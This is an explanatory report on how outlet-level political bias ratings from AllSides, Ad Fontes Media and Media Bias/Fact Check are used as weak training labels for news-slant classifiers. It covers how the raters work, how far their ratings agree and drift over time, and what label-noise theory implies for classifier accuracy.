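# Measuring political slant in AI-processed news: how far outlet bias ratings can be trusted as training labels

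## What slant, outlet ratings and weak labels are

Political slant is the systematic tendency of news to favour one political side through wording, emphasis or the choice of stories and facts. Three American organisations publish well-known ratings of it. AllSides sorts news outlets into Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right. Media Bias/Fact Check gives each outlet a score, negative on the left and positive on the right. Ad Fontes Media has analysts score individual articles and shows, then combines those scores into a rating for the outlet. Researchers and companies copy an outlet's rating onto every article it publishes, train software on the result, and use that software to sort or label news, or to check whether an AI system's summary leans to one side. How well this works depends on how well an outlet's rating predicts the slant of any one of its articles.

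### One battle in three reports

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares how three outlets began their reports on a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News reported that US forces had killed "at least 54 Iraqis" and captured eight while fending off two ambushes. The New York Times reported "as many as 54" dead insurgents, and added that Iraqis disputed the toll and that anger at America would rise. Al Jazeera's English site reported that US commanders had no proof of their figure, and that the only bodies at the city's hospital were civilians, including a child.

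None of these openings directly contradicts another. They differ partly by omission, which means leaving facts or voices out of a story that the outlet does cover. Only Fox mentions the eight prisoners, only the Times mentions the angry reaction, and only Al Jazeera mentions the hospital. The other differences are framing bias, which is slant in a story's wording, emphasis, tone and context. For example, "at least 54" presents 54 as a minimum, while "as many as 54" presents it as a maximum.

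Selection bias is slant in which events and topics an outlet covers or ignores, and in how prominently it covers them. The Samarra example does not show it, because no outlet skipped the battle or gave it little prominence. AllSides' *How to Spot 16 Types of Media Bias* illustrates it with two home pages captured at the same hour on 6 September 2019. ThinkProgress featured LGBT issues and cuts to welfare and school programmes, while The Epoch Times featured a hurricane, the arrest of illegal immigrants and the building of the border wall.

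These forms differ in how visible they are in a single article. Framing is visible in the wording. Omission usually shows only when the article is compared with another report or with the record. For example, AllSides cites a CNN piece on three years of rising hate-crime reports that left out that about 1,000 more agencies had begun contributing figures, and nothing in the piece would have alerted a reader to that. Selection bias does not show in a single article at all, so *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) calls an exhaustive database of stories essential for studying it. Software that processes one article at a time therefore has direct access to little besides framing.

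Authors use these terms differently, which makes their findings easy to misread. Gentzkow and colleagues use "selection" for the choice of facts within a story, which this report calls omission. *NeuS* (2022), a project on neutral news summaries, counts the biased choice of information as a kind of framing. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) uses the categories closest to those in this report, which are event selection, commission and omission, and labelling and word choice.

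Gentzkow and colleagues also treat bias as relative. One outlet can stand to the right of another, but it makes sense to call reporting unbiased, or to place it left or right of a true centre, only in special cases. The middle category in a rating scheme is therefore a relative position like the others. AllSides warns on its *Media Bias* page, which lists over 2,400 rated sources, that a Center outlet may still omit important perspectives or run biased articles.

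### Outlet ratings, article labels and weak labels

An outlet rating is a judgement of a whole news outlet's political position, while an article label is a judgement of one article's position, made by reading it. Ideally, a detector of slant in articles would learn from article labels, but these are scarce because reading takes time and readers disagree.

Rating outlets by hand takes considerable labour. Analysts at Ad Fontes Media have rated over 94,600 articles and shows, with at least one analyst from the left, one from the centre and one from the right on each. That is about twenty items for each of the 4,770 or so sources the company has fully rated, a tiny part of what most of them publish.

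Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019), in *DpgMedia2019*, tried both kinds of labelling on the same 11 Dutch newspapers. They gave every article its publisher's label, a method they describe as "fast and cheap", which produced 103,812 labelled articles. They also asked subscribers to judge articles they had read, which took about two months and 3,926 people and left 766 articles with a usable label. Even after filtering, the readers barely agreed on how partisan an article was. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

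Some of this disagreement depends on what researchers ask readers. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) had 354 Americans rate a pool of 300 articles for four kinds of bias, and gave different readers different definitions of each kind. The choice of definition moved the average rating by up to 0.84 points on a six-point scale for linguistic bias, but by only 0.19 for political bias. Readers given the same definition also agreed most about political bias, with an alpha of 0.56, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for the other kinds. Political slant seems to be among the easier kinds of bias to label, though an alpha of 0.56 still leaves plenty of disagreement about individual articles.

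A weak label is an imperfect but easily obtained label used for training or testing. Here it is an outlet's rating copied onto all its articles, so that nobody has to read each one to label it. Researchers also call this practice distant supervision. The dataset behind *HearHere* (2024), an AI-based news site meant to counter echo chambers, holds 719,256 articles, each labeled with its outlet's AllSides rating. The paper notes that earlier studies generally treat such ratings as the ground truth. The dataset includes only outlets whose rating had strong support in a vote, which makes the outlet ratings more secure but doesn't establish whether a particular article fits its outlet's rating.

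Yeh and colleagues assume that partisan publishers put out more partisan articles, so labels copied from publishers to their articles should hold more information than noise. Their data give this assumption little support. Readers judged 25% to 29% of the articles partisan at the three papers that the dataset labels partisan, and 24% at Algemeen Dagblad, which it labels non-partisan. Judged by those readers, the label "partisan" was wrong about three times in four. Across the 11 papers, the correlation between the publisher's partisanship and its share of partisan articles was 0.21. The papers were all close to the middle and the readers' judgements were not very reliable, so this is weak evidence against weak labels in general, but it shows that the assumption needs checking case by case.

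For American news, two checks give very different answers. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles with left, centre or right labels from AllSides and found that only 1,080 of them, or 3.11%, had a label different from their outlet's. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites that figure as grounds for accepting outlet-derived labels. Solaiman (2025), in *BiasLab*, had pairs of paid readers judge 300 articles from left- and right-leaning outlets:

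| Readers' verdict | Articles |
|---|---|
| Same side as the outlet's rating | 144 |
| Centre | 72 |
| Opposite side to the outlet's rating | 54 |
| Readers on opposite sides from each other | 30 |

Article labels differ from the outlet's in 3% of cases in one study and about half in the other. The most likely explanation is that the AllSides article labels are not independent of the outlet ratings. Baly and colleagues describe them as manual annotations of individual articles, but they cite the procedure AllSides uses to rate outlets, which combines blind surveys, editorial reviews and community feedback. *HearHere* also describes articles on AllSides as taking their class from the outlet. If so, the 3.11% is weak evidence of how often an article's content departs from its outlet's rating. Solaiman's figure is not a neutral estimate either, because the sample contained no centrist outlets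 and the readers worked mainly from three excerpts of each article.

### From the rating to the reader

Suppose CNN publishes a routine report on flood damage. Media Bias/Fact Check scores CNN at −3.6, so a developer who counts everything below −3.5 as left labels the flood report "left". No one judges the report's content at any point. Training then adjusts the classifier to answer "left" for text like the flood report. Later, the classifier labels an article from a small, unrated local paper "left" and gives a probability. A news site can print that label beside the headline or use it to balance a feed. A researcher can run the same classifier on the local article and on an AI summary of it, and report that the summary has moved the story left or right.

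The cut-off in this example comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which uses ±3.5 to sort 15 American outlets. CNN, NBC News and The Guardian are all rated −3.6, so a slightly higher cut-off would have reclassified three of the study's five left-leaning outlets as centrist.

AI-processed news, in what follows, means news that software selects, labels, ranks, summarises or rewrites before it reaches a reader. Outlet ratings enter the study of such news at different points, and not always through a classifier:

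- *Ranking.* *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) judges the news in Google's search results by outlet. It takes ratings for 951 outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check and adds 307 from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.
- *Labelling.* *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) asks nine large language models to classify 12,000 articles from the corpus that Baly and colleagues built, with the AllSides labels as the answer key.
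- *Summarising.* Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Outlet ratings only group the articles here. The slant scores come from GPT-5.2 as a language-model rater, that is, a large language model that researchers ask to judge the slant of a text.
- *Rewriting.* *NeuS* starts from sets of reports that AllSides has gathered on one issue from left, centre and right, and aims to produce a single neutral account.

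An error in the ratings would directly change the slant measured in the search audit. In the browser study, it would put an article in the wrong group but would not change its slant score.

### Training and testing a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one class from a fixed list, here usually left, centre or right. Developers divide labelled articles into three sets. For each article in the training set, the program converts the text into numbers, computes a probability for every class, and compares the result with the label. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program's internal weights slightly to make the labelled class more probable next time. After many thousands of these steps, the program reproduces most of the training labels. Developers use the validation set, which plays no part in these adjustments, to choose between versions and to stop training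 before the program merely memorises the training articles. They keep the test set aside until the end and use it to calculate the published score.

The procedure treats the labels as correct throughout. If the test labels are weak labels too, a high score shows that the classifier can predict an outlet's rating, but not necessarily that it can detect slant. A classifier can even score well by outlet recognition, which means identifying a publisher's house style and answering with that publisher's rating. To guard against this, Baly and colleagues used a held-out-outlet test, drawing 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets and training one version of their classifier only on articles from other outlets. For comparison, they trained another version on a random split, in which the same 12 outlets also appeared in the training data.

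Accuracy is the share of texts on which the classifier's answer matches the label. It is misleading when one class is much more common than the rest. If 80 of 100 articles are centre, 10 left and 10 right, a program that always answers "centre" is 80% accurate but never identifies a left or right article.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the program's labels for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the articles in that class that the program labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. The always-centre program has an F1 of 0.89 for centre and 0 for left and right, so its macro-F1 is about 0.30. Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ nearly as much in real results. Xia and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's five-point slant scores against a human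 annotator's on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and found an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.47. Most errors were one point off on the scale, which macro-F1 counts as heavily as confusing far left with far right.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, human or machine, beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

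Two annotators in the browser study labelled 269 summary sentences for whether the source article supported them. They agreed on 87%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. This means they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, as happens when most items belong to one class. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters and graded scales.

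### Two questions

Article labels borrowed from outlet ratings may measure an outlet's reputation, its opinion pages or its choice of topics instead of slant. Any of these could be a fair basis for rating the outlet and still fit a given article badly.

Models trained on these labels may repeat political bias or amplify it, meaning that they show a stronger political pattern than the labels or texts they learned from. Unreliable labels do not by themselves show that a model will amplify bias. Random errors may largely cancel out over a hundred thousand articles, whereas a consistent error, such as marking every plain report from one side's outlets as partisan, gives the model a pattern to learn. Testing for amplification also requires a measure of slant that does not come from the outlet ratings. The obvious candidate is the judgement of people who have read the articles, but they often disagree.

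## How rating organisations judge outlets, and how far they agree

AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check all rate outlets by having people judge a sample of their output. They differ in who judges, how much the judges read, and how they turn the judgements into a number. Anyone who uses an outlet's rating to label its articles also adopts these choices, including whether opinion columns count towards the rating.

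### AllSides

AllSides scores outlets from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). A score of −3.00 or lower is Left, −2.99 to −1.00 is Lean Left, and −0.99 to +0.99 is Center. The categories on the right mirror those on the left. AllSides can use several methods to set a score, and each outlet's page lists the ones it used.

The editorial review is the most elaborate method. Six to nine reviewers, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, examine the outlet's home page, headlines, articles and photos, going back as far as six months. According to AllSides, each reviewer first reads and forms a view alone. The reviewers then meet to explain what they saw, and sometimes change one another's minds. Finally, each gives a number from −6 to +6. AllSides averages the numbers within the left, centre and right groups, then averages the three results. The panel can substitute a different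 number only if everyone present agrees on it.

In a May 2026 review of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, AllSides averaged the scores within its left, centre and right groups of reviewers, then averaged the three results. According to its *Associated Press* page, the two left-leaning reviewers gave AP −2.5 and −2.2, and the two right-leaning reviewers both gave −3.0. One centrist gave −4.2, and the published result implies that the other gave about −3.0. The group averages are therefore −2.35, −3.0 and −3.6, which average −2.98. Four of the six reviewers had put AP in the Left category, which starts at −3.0, but the panel's result was Lean Left by two hundredths of a point.

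In AllSides's blind surveys, members of the public read headlines and articles with the branding removed and then rate the outlet. Removing the branding is AllSides's main safeguard against rating an outlet's reputation, since its editorial reviewers know which outlet they are looking at. AllSides averages the answers within each of five self-described political groups, from Left to Right, and then averages across the groups. However, respondents see only a small selection of articles, without photos. Poynter (2021), the website of a journalism institute, reported that AllSides finds these unpaid readers through its own newsletter, website and social media. Averaging by group corrects for the volunteers' political mix, but not for their unusual interest in media bias.

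In an independent review, a single AllSides reviewer reads some of the outlet's content and draws a general conclusion about its bias. AllSides calls this its lowest level of analysis and typically uses it for a first rating, or for outlets that are open about their politics. It sometimes considers third-party data, such as academic studies and surveys. Readers can vote on whether they agree with a rating, but their votes can only prompt a new review.

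AllSides combines editorial reviews and blind surveys into one score, usually by averaging, and gives older results less weight. A review has full weight for seven months, 55% after 15 months and 10% after two years. An editorial panel may look at blind survey results before it settles its number, so the two methods are not fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

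AllSides also gives each rating a confidence level, based on how many methods it applied and how consistent the results were. It has only medium confidence in AP's rating, even though AP's page lists eight editorial reviews since 2018. A dataset that records only the category loses this information, so one person's first impression of a small site counts the same as a rating based on years of panel reviews.

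In February 2026 AllSides (2026) introduced a quicker method, the editorial review survey. AllSides draws 15 headlines and 7 full articles at random from an outlet's home page over several days, and six reviewers score each item without a group discussion. Full articles count for more than headlines, and the result carries the same weight as an ordinary editorial review. This is closer to article labelling than the older method, because every item gets its own score. In the first trial, of the political site The Bulwark, reviewers saw most of the full articles as Left but noted that bias varied between articles.

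### Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check

Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (updated July 2026), describe how Ad Fontes Media rates articles using politically balanced panels of three analysts. Each analyst scores the article from −42 to +42 for bias, and separately for reliability. If the scores lie within eight points of one another, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article and may revise their scores, and if they still differ too much, a second panel takes over. The bias score reflects the political positions an article promotes, its language, and what it covers or omits compared with other reports.

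Ad Fontes calculates an outlet's score as a weighted average of its article scores, giving more weight to articles far from zero. It keeps the exact formula secret. Suppose an outlet publishes three neutral reports and one column that scores −20. The plain average is −5, which falls in the middle category, but the company's formula would place the outlet further left. Otero and colleagues say that The New York Times skews left and The Wall Street Journal skews right largely because of their opinion sections. Analysts also pick the most prominent articles, partly because many publishers promote opinionated pieces that are untypical of their output. Both choices make sense for describing what an outlet's audience sees, but they are a drawback for labelling articles because they pull the outlet's score away from its ordinary news reports.

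Ad Fontes also has labels for individual articles, and since 2023 it has offered ratings from a model trained on them. The model scores about 150,000 articles a day and differs from the human score by about four points on average. The standard deviation between human analysts is about three points. The model covers outlets that analysts have already rated, so the four-point average is not evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar outlets.

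Media Bias/Fact Check works from a rubric. Under the version in force since January 2025, Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives each outlet four marks between −10 and +10 and weights them as follows:

bias = 0.35 × economic position + 0.35 × social position + 0.15 × balance of straight news + 0.15 × editorial bias

The economic mark runs from communism to laissez-faire capitalism, and the social mark from strong progressive liberalism to strong traditional conservatism. Totals from −1.9 to +1.9 count as Least Biased, −2.0 to −4.9 as Left-Center, and −5.0 to −7.9 as Left, with the same steps on the right. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and a primary editor makes the final decision on every rating.

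Only 15% of the score directly measures the balance of news reporting, although most training articles are news reports. An outlet with perfectly balanced news stories would total −5.1 and be rated Left if it scored −5 for economics, −7.5 for social issues and −5 for editorials. Weak labelling would then mark each of its balanced stories as "left". An outlet that scored −10 for news and 0 for everything else would total −1.5 and count as Least Biased, though this is unlikely in practice because one-sided news usually reveals a position on social or economic issues.

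*Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) criticises this rubric and the mismatch between the seven categories in the published method and the five-point scale in the data. Media Bias/Fact Check replies to such objections in general terms. It says that there is no accepted scientific standard for measuring media bias, that its ratings are structured human judgements, and that researchers should use them only for whole outlets. Copying an outlet's rating onto an article goes against the last point. The site also cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that mention it.

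AllSides avoids rubrics on principle. It gives the example of a story with a neutral photo, scored 0 for bias, and a sensational headline, scored 8. A rubric that averages them would give the story a moderate bias score, while most readers would think the headline outweighs the photo. But when a panel relies on overall impressions, an outsider cannot reconstruct why it chose −2.5 and not −3.0.

### What "centre" means

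The three organisations define the centre by different standards, and none defines it as an absence of bias. AllSides aims to capture the average judgement of Americans across the political spectrum, so an outlet could change category when American opinion shifts, even if its coverage stays the same. Ad Fontes ties its scale to politicians, placing the boundary between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" at the current positions of the median leaders of the two main parties. On Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, zero means support for a mixed economy and a neutral stance on social values.

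The middle category also holds very different kinds of content. According to Otero and colleagues, an article or outlet can be placed there because it argues for centrist positions, sets biased arguments from both sides against each other, reports facts plainly, or has nothing to do with politics. Training a classifier on such outlets therefore gives all four kinds of content the same "centre" label.

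AllSides states that it rates political perspective only, not accuracy or credibility, and that "center doesn't mean better". Ad Fontes scores reliability on a separate scale and notes that content in the middle for bias can still be unreliable. A Center label therefore doesn't indicate whether an article is true, although readers easily assume it does.

Ratings of foreign outlets need particular care because the standard is American. AllSides' *Media Bias Chart* (2019), updated in November 2026, lists both the BBC and The Telegraph, a British newspaper with a long conservative tradition, as Center. Since March 2025, Ad Fontes has judged foreign outlets that mainly cover their own country against that country's politics. Media Bias/Fact Check says its method is still primarily tailored to the United States.

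### How ratings change over time

AP's record at AllSides shows how much a rating can move:

| Date | AllSides rating of AP |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Center overall, Lean Left for its politics section |
| August 2022 | Lean Left |
| November 2024 | Left (−3.1, from −1.3) |
| April 2025 | Left (−3.02) |
| May 2026 | Lean Left (−2.93) |

AllSides first rated AP's politics section separately in 2020, while noting that AP as a whole bordered on Lean Left. AP's rating moved the most in November 2024, when AllSides also moved The Guardian from Lean Left (−2.4) to Left (−3.5). The latest change means little because, as AllSides explains in *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026), AP has been on the boundary for years and any single review can move it either way.

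Some of the movement comes from the measurement itself. In October 2024, 707 Americans rated AP −3.72 on average in a blind survey. A second blind survey that December averaged −2.03, a difference almost as wide as the whole Lean Left category. A presidential election fell between the two surveys, so AP's subject matter may have changed, but it is hard to believe its slant moved that far in two months. Editorial reviews during and after that period were steadier, ranging from −2.83 to −3.10. This is partly because many of the same kinds of expert discuss the same material, which does not make the reviews more accurate.

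How much a rating change affects a dataset depends on how many classes the dataset uses. With five classes, AP's articles would have changed label in November 2024 and again in May 2026. With three classes, where Left and Lean Left both become "left", neither move changes the label, but an earlier one does. A developer who copied AllSides ratings in 2020 would have marked AP's articles "centre", and one who did so in 2023 would have marked the same articles "left". The Bulwark's rating shifted further, from Lean Right to Left (−3.57) after AllSides' December 2025 review, so datasets built before and after that change put its articles on opposite sides.

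A 2020 rating may well be the best available guide to what an outlet published in 2020. Problems arise when researchers mix periods, for example by applying current ratings to a ten-year archive or testing on recent articles with labels from an old download. Ad Fontes has begun phasing out article scores more than five years old, and AllSides discounts a two-year-old review by 90%, but the labels in a downloaded dataset keep their full weight unless someone updates them.

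Re-rating outlets also changes how many fall into each class. AllSides' *We Rated Our Own Bias* (2025) says that the company's Center category has shrunk in recent years, and gives this as one possible reason why its daily news roundups took 30% of their articles from Center outlets in the first half of 2025, down from 33% in 2023. Someone auditing a news feed's balance over several years could likewise mistake a change in the ratings for a change in the feed.

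### How far ratings agree with each other and with other measures

Researchers have mostly compared the rating organisations with measures of who reads or shares an outlet's work. *DomainDemo* (2025) uses a panel of American Twitter users matched to voter records, covering 2011 to 2022. Each website gets a score of

(R − D) ÷ (R + D)

where R is the share of the panel's Republicans who posted a link to the site, and D is the same share for Democrats. The score runs from −1, when only Democrats share the site, to +1, when only Republicans do. CNN scores −0.13, which means that Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to share it. Zero marks equal sharing by the two parties and does not imply neutral content.

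*Media Bias Monitor* (Ribeiro, Henrique and colleagues, 2018) also rates outlets by their audience, using the figures Facebook gives advertisers on how many users of each political leaning are interested in a page. The team scored each group from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) and averaged the scores across each outlet's audience. The table shows how both audience measures correlate with other ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

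| Audience measure | Compared with | Outlets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter sharing | Media Bias/Fact Check | 2,986 | 0.77 |
| Twitter sharing | AllSides | 189 | 0.74 |
| Twitter sharing | Ratings by online crowd workers | 358 | 0.49 |
| Twitter sharing | Three other social-media measures | 179 to 2,480 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Facebook interest | AllSides | 81 | 0.77 |
| Facebook interest | Pew Research Center audience survey | 32 | 0.97 |
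| Facebook interest | Crowd judgements of articles | 15 | 0.87 |

The rating organisations and the audience measures put outlets in broadly the same order. The audience measures agree even more closely with each other, but they share a method and so may share its errors. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.96 between two of them and notes one source of such error, which is that people sometimes share an article to denounce it. AllSides has only five categories, so dozens of outlets with different audiences share a single value, which also somewhat lowers its correlation with the audience measures.

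Fewer and smaller studies compare ratings with the text of articles. For *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), annotators scored 15 articles from each of eight outlets. One annotator's outlet averages correlated at 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check, over seven outlets, and at 0.93 with Ad Fontes, over eight. Agreement was equally strong after a second annotator was added. With so few outlets, a few obviously partisan ones can produce correlations that high. *Are There Echo Chambers in the US News Ecosystem?* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.45 between AllSides ratings and a text-based measure from 2005. The reported significance level implies that about 37 outlets appeared in both, and nearly two decades of change could account for much of the disagreement.

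For weak labels, which outlets the measures disagree on matters more than how strongly the measures correlate. In most of the mismatches Ribeiro and colleagues found with AllSides, AllSides rated the outlet Center and their Facebook measure placed it on the liberal side. The main examples were BBC, CNN and Reuters, with Facebook scores of −0.52, −0.34 and −0.45. The earlier study of Facebook sharing and the study of crowd-judged articles also placed these three on the liberal side. NPR, Al Jazeera and FiveThirtyEight showed the same pattern on the two Facebook measures. An outlet with a liberal audience may not have liberal content, since liberals may prefer a certain kind of straight reporting. But these are large outlets, so disagreement over a few of them can change the labels on a large share of a dataset's articles.

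Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform shift. If one organisation rated every outlet exactly one step further left than another did, the correlation would be perfect but many of the labels would differ. The ratings for AP differ in a similar way. AllSides rates it −2.93 on a scale that ends at −6, almost halfway to the left edge. Ad Fontes Media's *AP Bias and Reliability* page gives it −2.24 on a scale that ends at −42 and calls it "Middle". The same AP article would be labelled "left" in a dataset built on AllSides ratings and "centre" in one built on Ad Fontes ratings.

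Some disagreements arise because organisations rate different parts of an outlet. AllSides rates The Wall Street Journal's news pages separately from its opinion pages and calls them Center, while Ad Fontes rates news and opinion together and finds that the paper skews right. Similar scores can also mean different things. The Guardian gets −3.5 from AllSides, which makes it Left, and −3.6 from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose longer scale makes that only Left-Center.

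### Critics and the raters' replies

Poynter's article quotes two outside experts, journalism ethicist Kelly McBride and communications professor Tim Groeling, who both praised the stated methods of AllSides and Ad Fontes. McBride worried that relying too much on the charts would give some readers "a false level of faith" in outlets that had all made serious mistakes. She also thought it made little sense to rate local news for bias, because local outlets respond to communities with different politics. If she is right, training labels have the same problem, since a national left-right scale may misplace a local paper whose coverage follows the concerns of its town.

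Vanessa Otero, who founded Ad Fontes, accepted that a chart loses nuance but defended it as a shortcut for people who would never read a long analysis. She also took complaints from both left and right as a sign that the chart works, but this is weak evidence because a rater who made large random errors would annoy both sides too. The complaints are not evenly matched either. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, reported a study in which the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, accused Ad Fontes of favouring left-leaning outlets. That finding could reflect either a biased rater or a real difference between the outlets.

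*Bias Busters* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) questions the raters' authority. Joan Donovan, a journalism professor at Boston University, compares some of these organisations to "a referee in a game that has very few rules". The article also reports that AllSides earns most of its revenue from client services, and that its clients include AP, Newsweek and the owner of Politico, which are the kind of news organisations it rates. This is a conflict of interest, though AP's ratings give no sign that paying AllSides leads to better treatment.

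AllSides acknowledges in its description of the editorial review that no "accurate" measure of media bias exists, and it presents its mix of panels and surveys as a way to balance subjective judgements. Henry Brechter, its editor in chief, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the current system is too confined to the left/right binary.

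## What theory says about errors in borrowed labels

An article that does not fit the rating copied from its outlet has a wrong label, an error statisticians call label noise. They have worked out how much noise a classifier can tolerate and when a larger dataset makes up for it. Both depend on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### The noise rate

The noise rate, ρ, is the share of articles whose own slant differs from their outlet's rating. If careful readers would change 250 of 1,000 labels copied from outlets, ρ is 0.25. That value is realistic when the only labels are left and right, since 27% of the articles that Solaiman's readers placed on either side fell on the opposite side from their outlet.

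This definition assumes that each article has a true slant. Readers often disagree about it, so "true" has to mean something like the verdict a large panel of careful readers would reach. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly treats labelling as a measurement whose error has a random part and a systematic part.

A single rate cannot show which labels are wrong. For that, a developer needs a table with the probability of each true label given each outlet rating. The figures in this one are invented:

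| Outlet's rating | Article is left | Article is centre | Article is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Centre | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

If left, centre and right outlets each supply a third of the articles, ρ is 0.33, and the errors fall mostly on centre articles. Of 300 articles, 150 are truly centre, and 70 of these (47%) carry a partisan label because a left or right outlet published them. Only 15 of the 75 truly left articles (20%) carry a wrong label. If centre outlets instead supply a tenth of the articles and left and right outlets split the rest, about 80% of truly centre articles carry a partisan label, even though no outlet has changed what it publishes.

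Theorists usually work with a table that gives the probability of each observed label for each true label. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call it the noise transition matrix. Converting it into the reverse table, which gives the probability of each true label for each observed label, requires knowing the mix of ratings in the dataset, so a table estimated on one collection of news may not fit another.

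### If the errors were independent

Suppose that there are two classes, and that a classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels. The classifier then agrees with a label either because both are right or because both are wrong. If A is the classifier's true accuracy,

observed agreement = A(1 − ρ) + (1 − A)ρ

With A = 0.90 and ρ = 0.25, the two parts are 0.675 and 0.025, and the observed agreement is 0.70. A developer who knows ρ can work backwards:

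A = (observed agreement − ρ) ÷ (1 − 2ρ) = (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.50 = 0.90

So a classifier that looks mediocre against weak labels may be good. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the same relation in terms of errors and shows that expected scores still rank classifiers by true accuracy as long as ρ is below one half. The noise makes the differences between scores smaller. For example, true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 become scores of 0.70 and 0.65.

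Smaller differences take more articles to detect. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many noisy test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and concluded that the number can be surprisingly low. In the example here, comparing the variances of the two accuracy estimates gives about nine, and copying nine labels may well cost less than carefully reading one article.

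The correction is only as good as the value of ρ, however. For an observed agreement of 0.70, it gives:

| Assumed noise rate | Implied true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 |

Baly and colleagues' comparison of article and outlet labels would suggest the top row of the table, and Solaiman's would suggest a row near the bottom. With three classes, a wrong answer matches a wrong label less often than with two, because each article has two possible wrong labels. If errors spread evenly over both, the observed agreement in the worked example is 0.69 instead of 0.70.

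### When the classifier recognises the outlet

The formula fails if the classifier tends to make the same mistakes as the labels. A model that recognises every publisher agrees with every weak label, including the wrong ones. It scores 1.00 against those labels, but its true accuracy is 0.75 because a quarter of them are wrong.

| Classifier (ρ = 0.25) | Agreement with outlet ratings | True accuracy |
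|---|---|---|
| Judges content only | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Recognises the outlet of a random half of the articles | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| Recognises every outlet | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Here the score rises as the measurement gets worse, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of the three versions would discard the best one.

In this example, a perfect judge of content would score 1 − ρ, or 0.75, against the weak labels. Any classifier that scores higher must be reproducing some of the wrong labels, unless ρ is smaller than the developer believes, so a very high score is a reason for suspicion.

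Lam and Stork also derive bounds on the true error rate for cases where the classifier and the labeller are not independent. With two classes, the classifier is wrong whenever it agrees with a wrong label or disagrees with a right one. Suppose it disagrees with 30% of the labels and 25% of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels are among the disagreements, the classifier is wrong on only 5% of articles. If none of them are, it is wrong on 55%. Without the independence assumption, a measured accuracy of 0.70 is therefore compatible with any true accuracy from 0.45 to 0.95.

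A similar problem has occurred in document classification. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. They found that about 10.5% of the 400,000 labels are wrong, yet the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole, the model must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. Part of the reason is that 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits that made them public, and a classifier that saw only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points. A newspaper's house style could give a slant classifier a similar shortcut, but experiments on outlets absent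 from its training data are needed to show how much it does.

### Errors that more articles do not remove

A classifier in effect learns how often each label accompanies each kind of text, and answers with the most common one. Suppose plain flood reports are truly centre, but random mistakes give 30% of them another label. The wrong labels might outnumber the right ones in a sample of ten reports, but almost certainly not in a sample of 10,000, so a classifier trained on the larger sample learns "centre". Random noise therefore increases the number of examples the classifier needs without changing what it eventually learns. In a standard theorem that Diochnos presents, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with 1 ÷ (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the noise rate. This factor is 4 at a noise rate of 0.25 and 25 at 0.40.

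Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that for two classes the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on true labels, even if some texts are far more likely to be mislabeled than others. The result requires that each text's chance of being mislabeled is below one half and does not depend on its true class.

Outlet ratings can break the first requirement in several ways. If most reports on LGBT issues in a dataset come from left-rated outlets, a neutral report on the subject will usually be labeled "left", and the classifier will learn to treat the topic itself as left-wing. Adding another 100,000 articles from the same outlets would only make it more confident in this error. Errors can also depend on an article's date. If a dataset mixes AP's older and newer ratings, the classifier might come to associate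 the news events of a particular year with one side.

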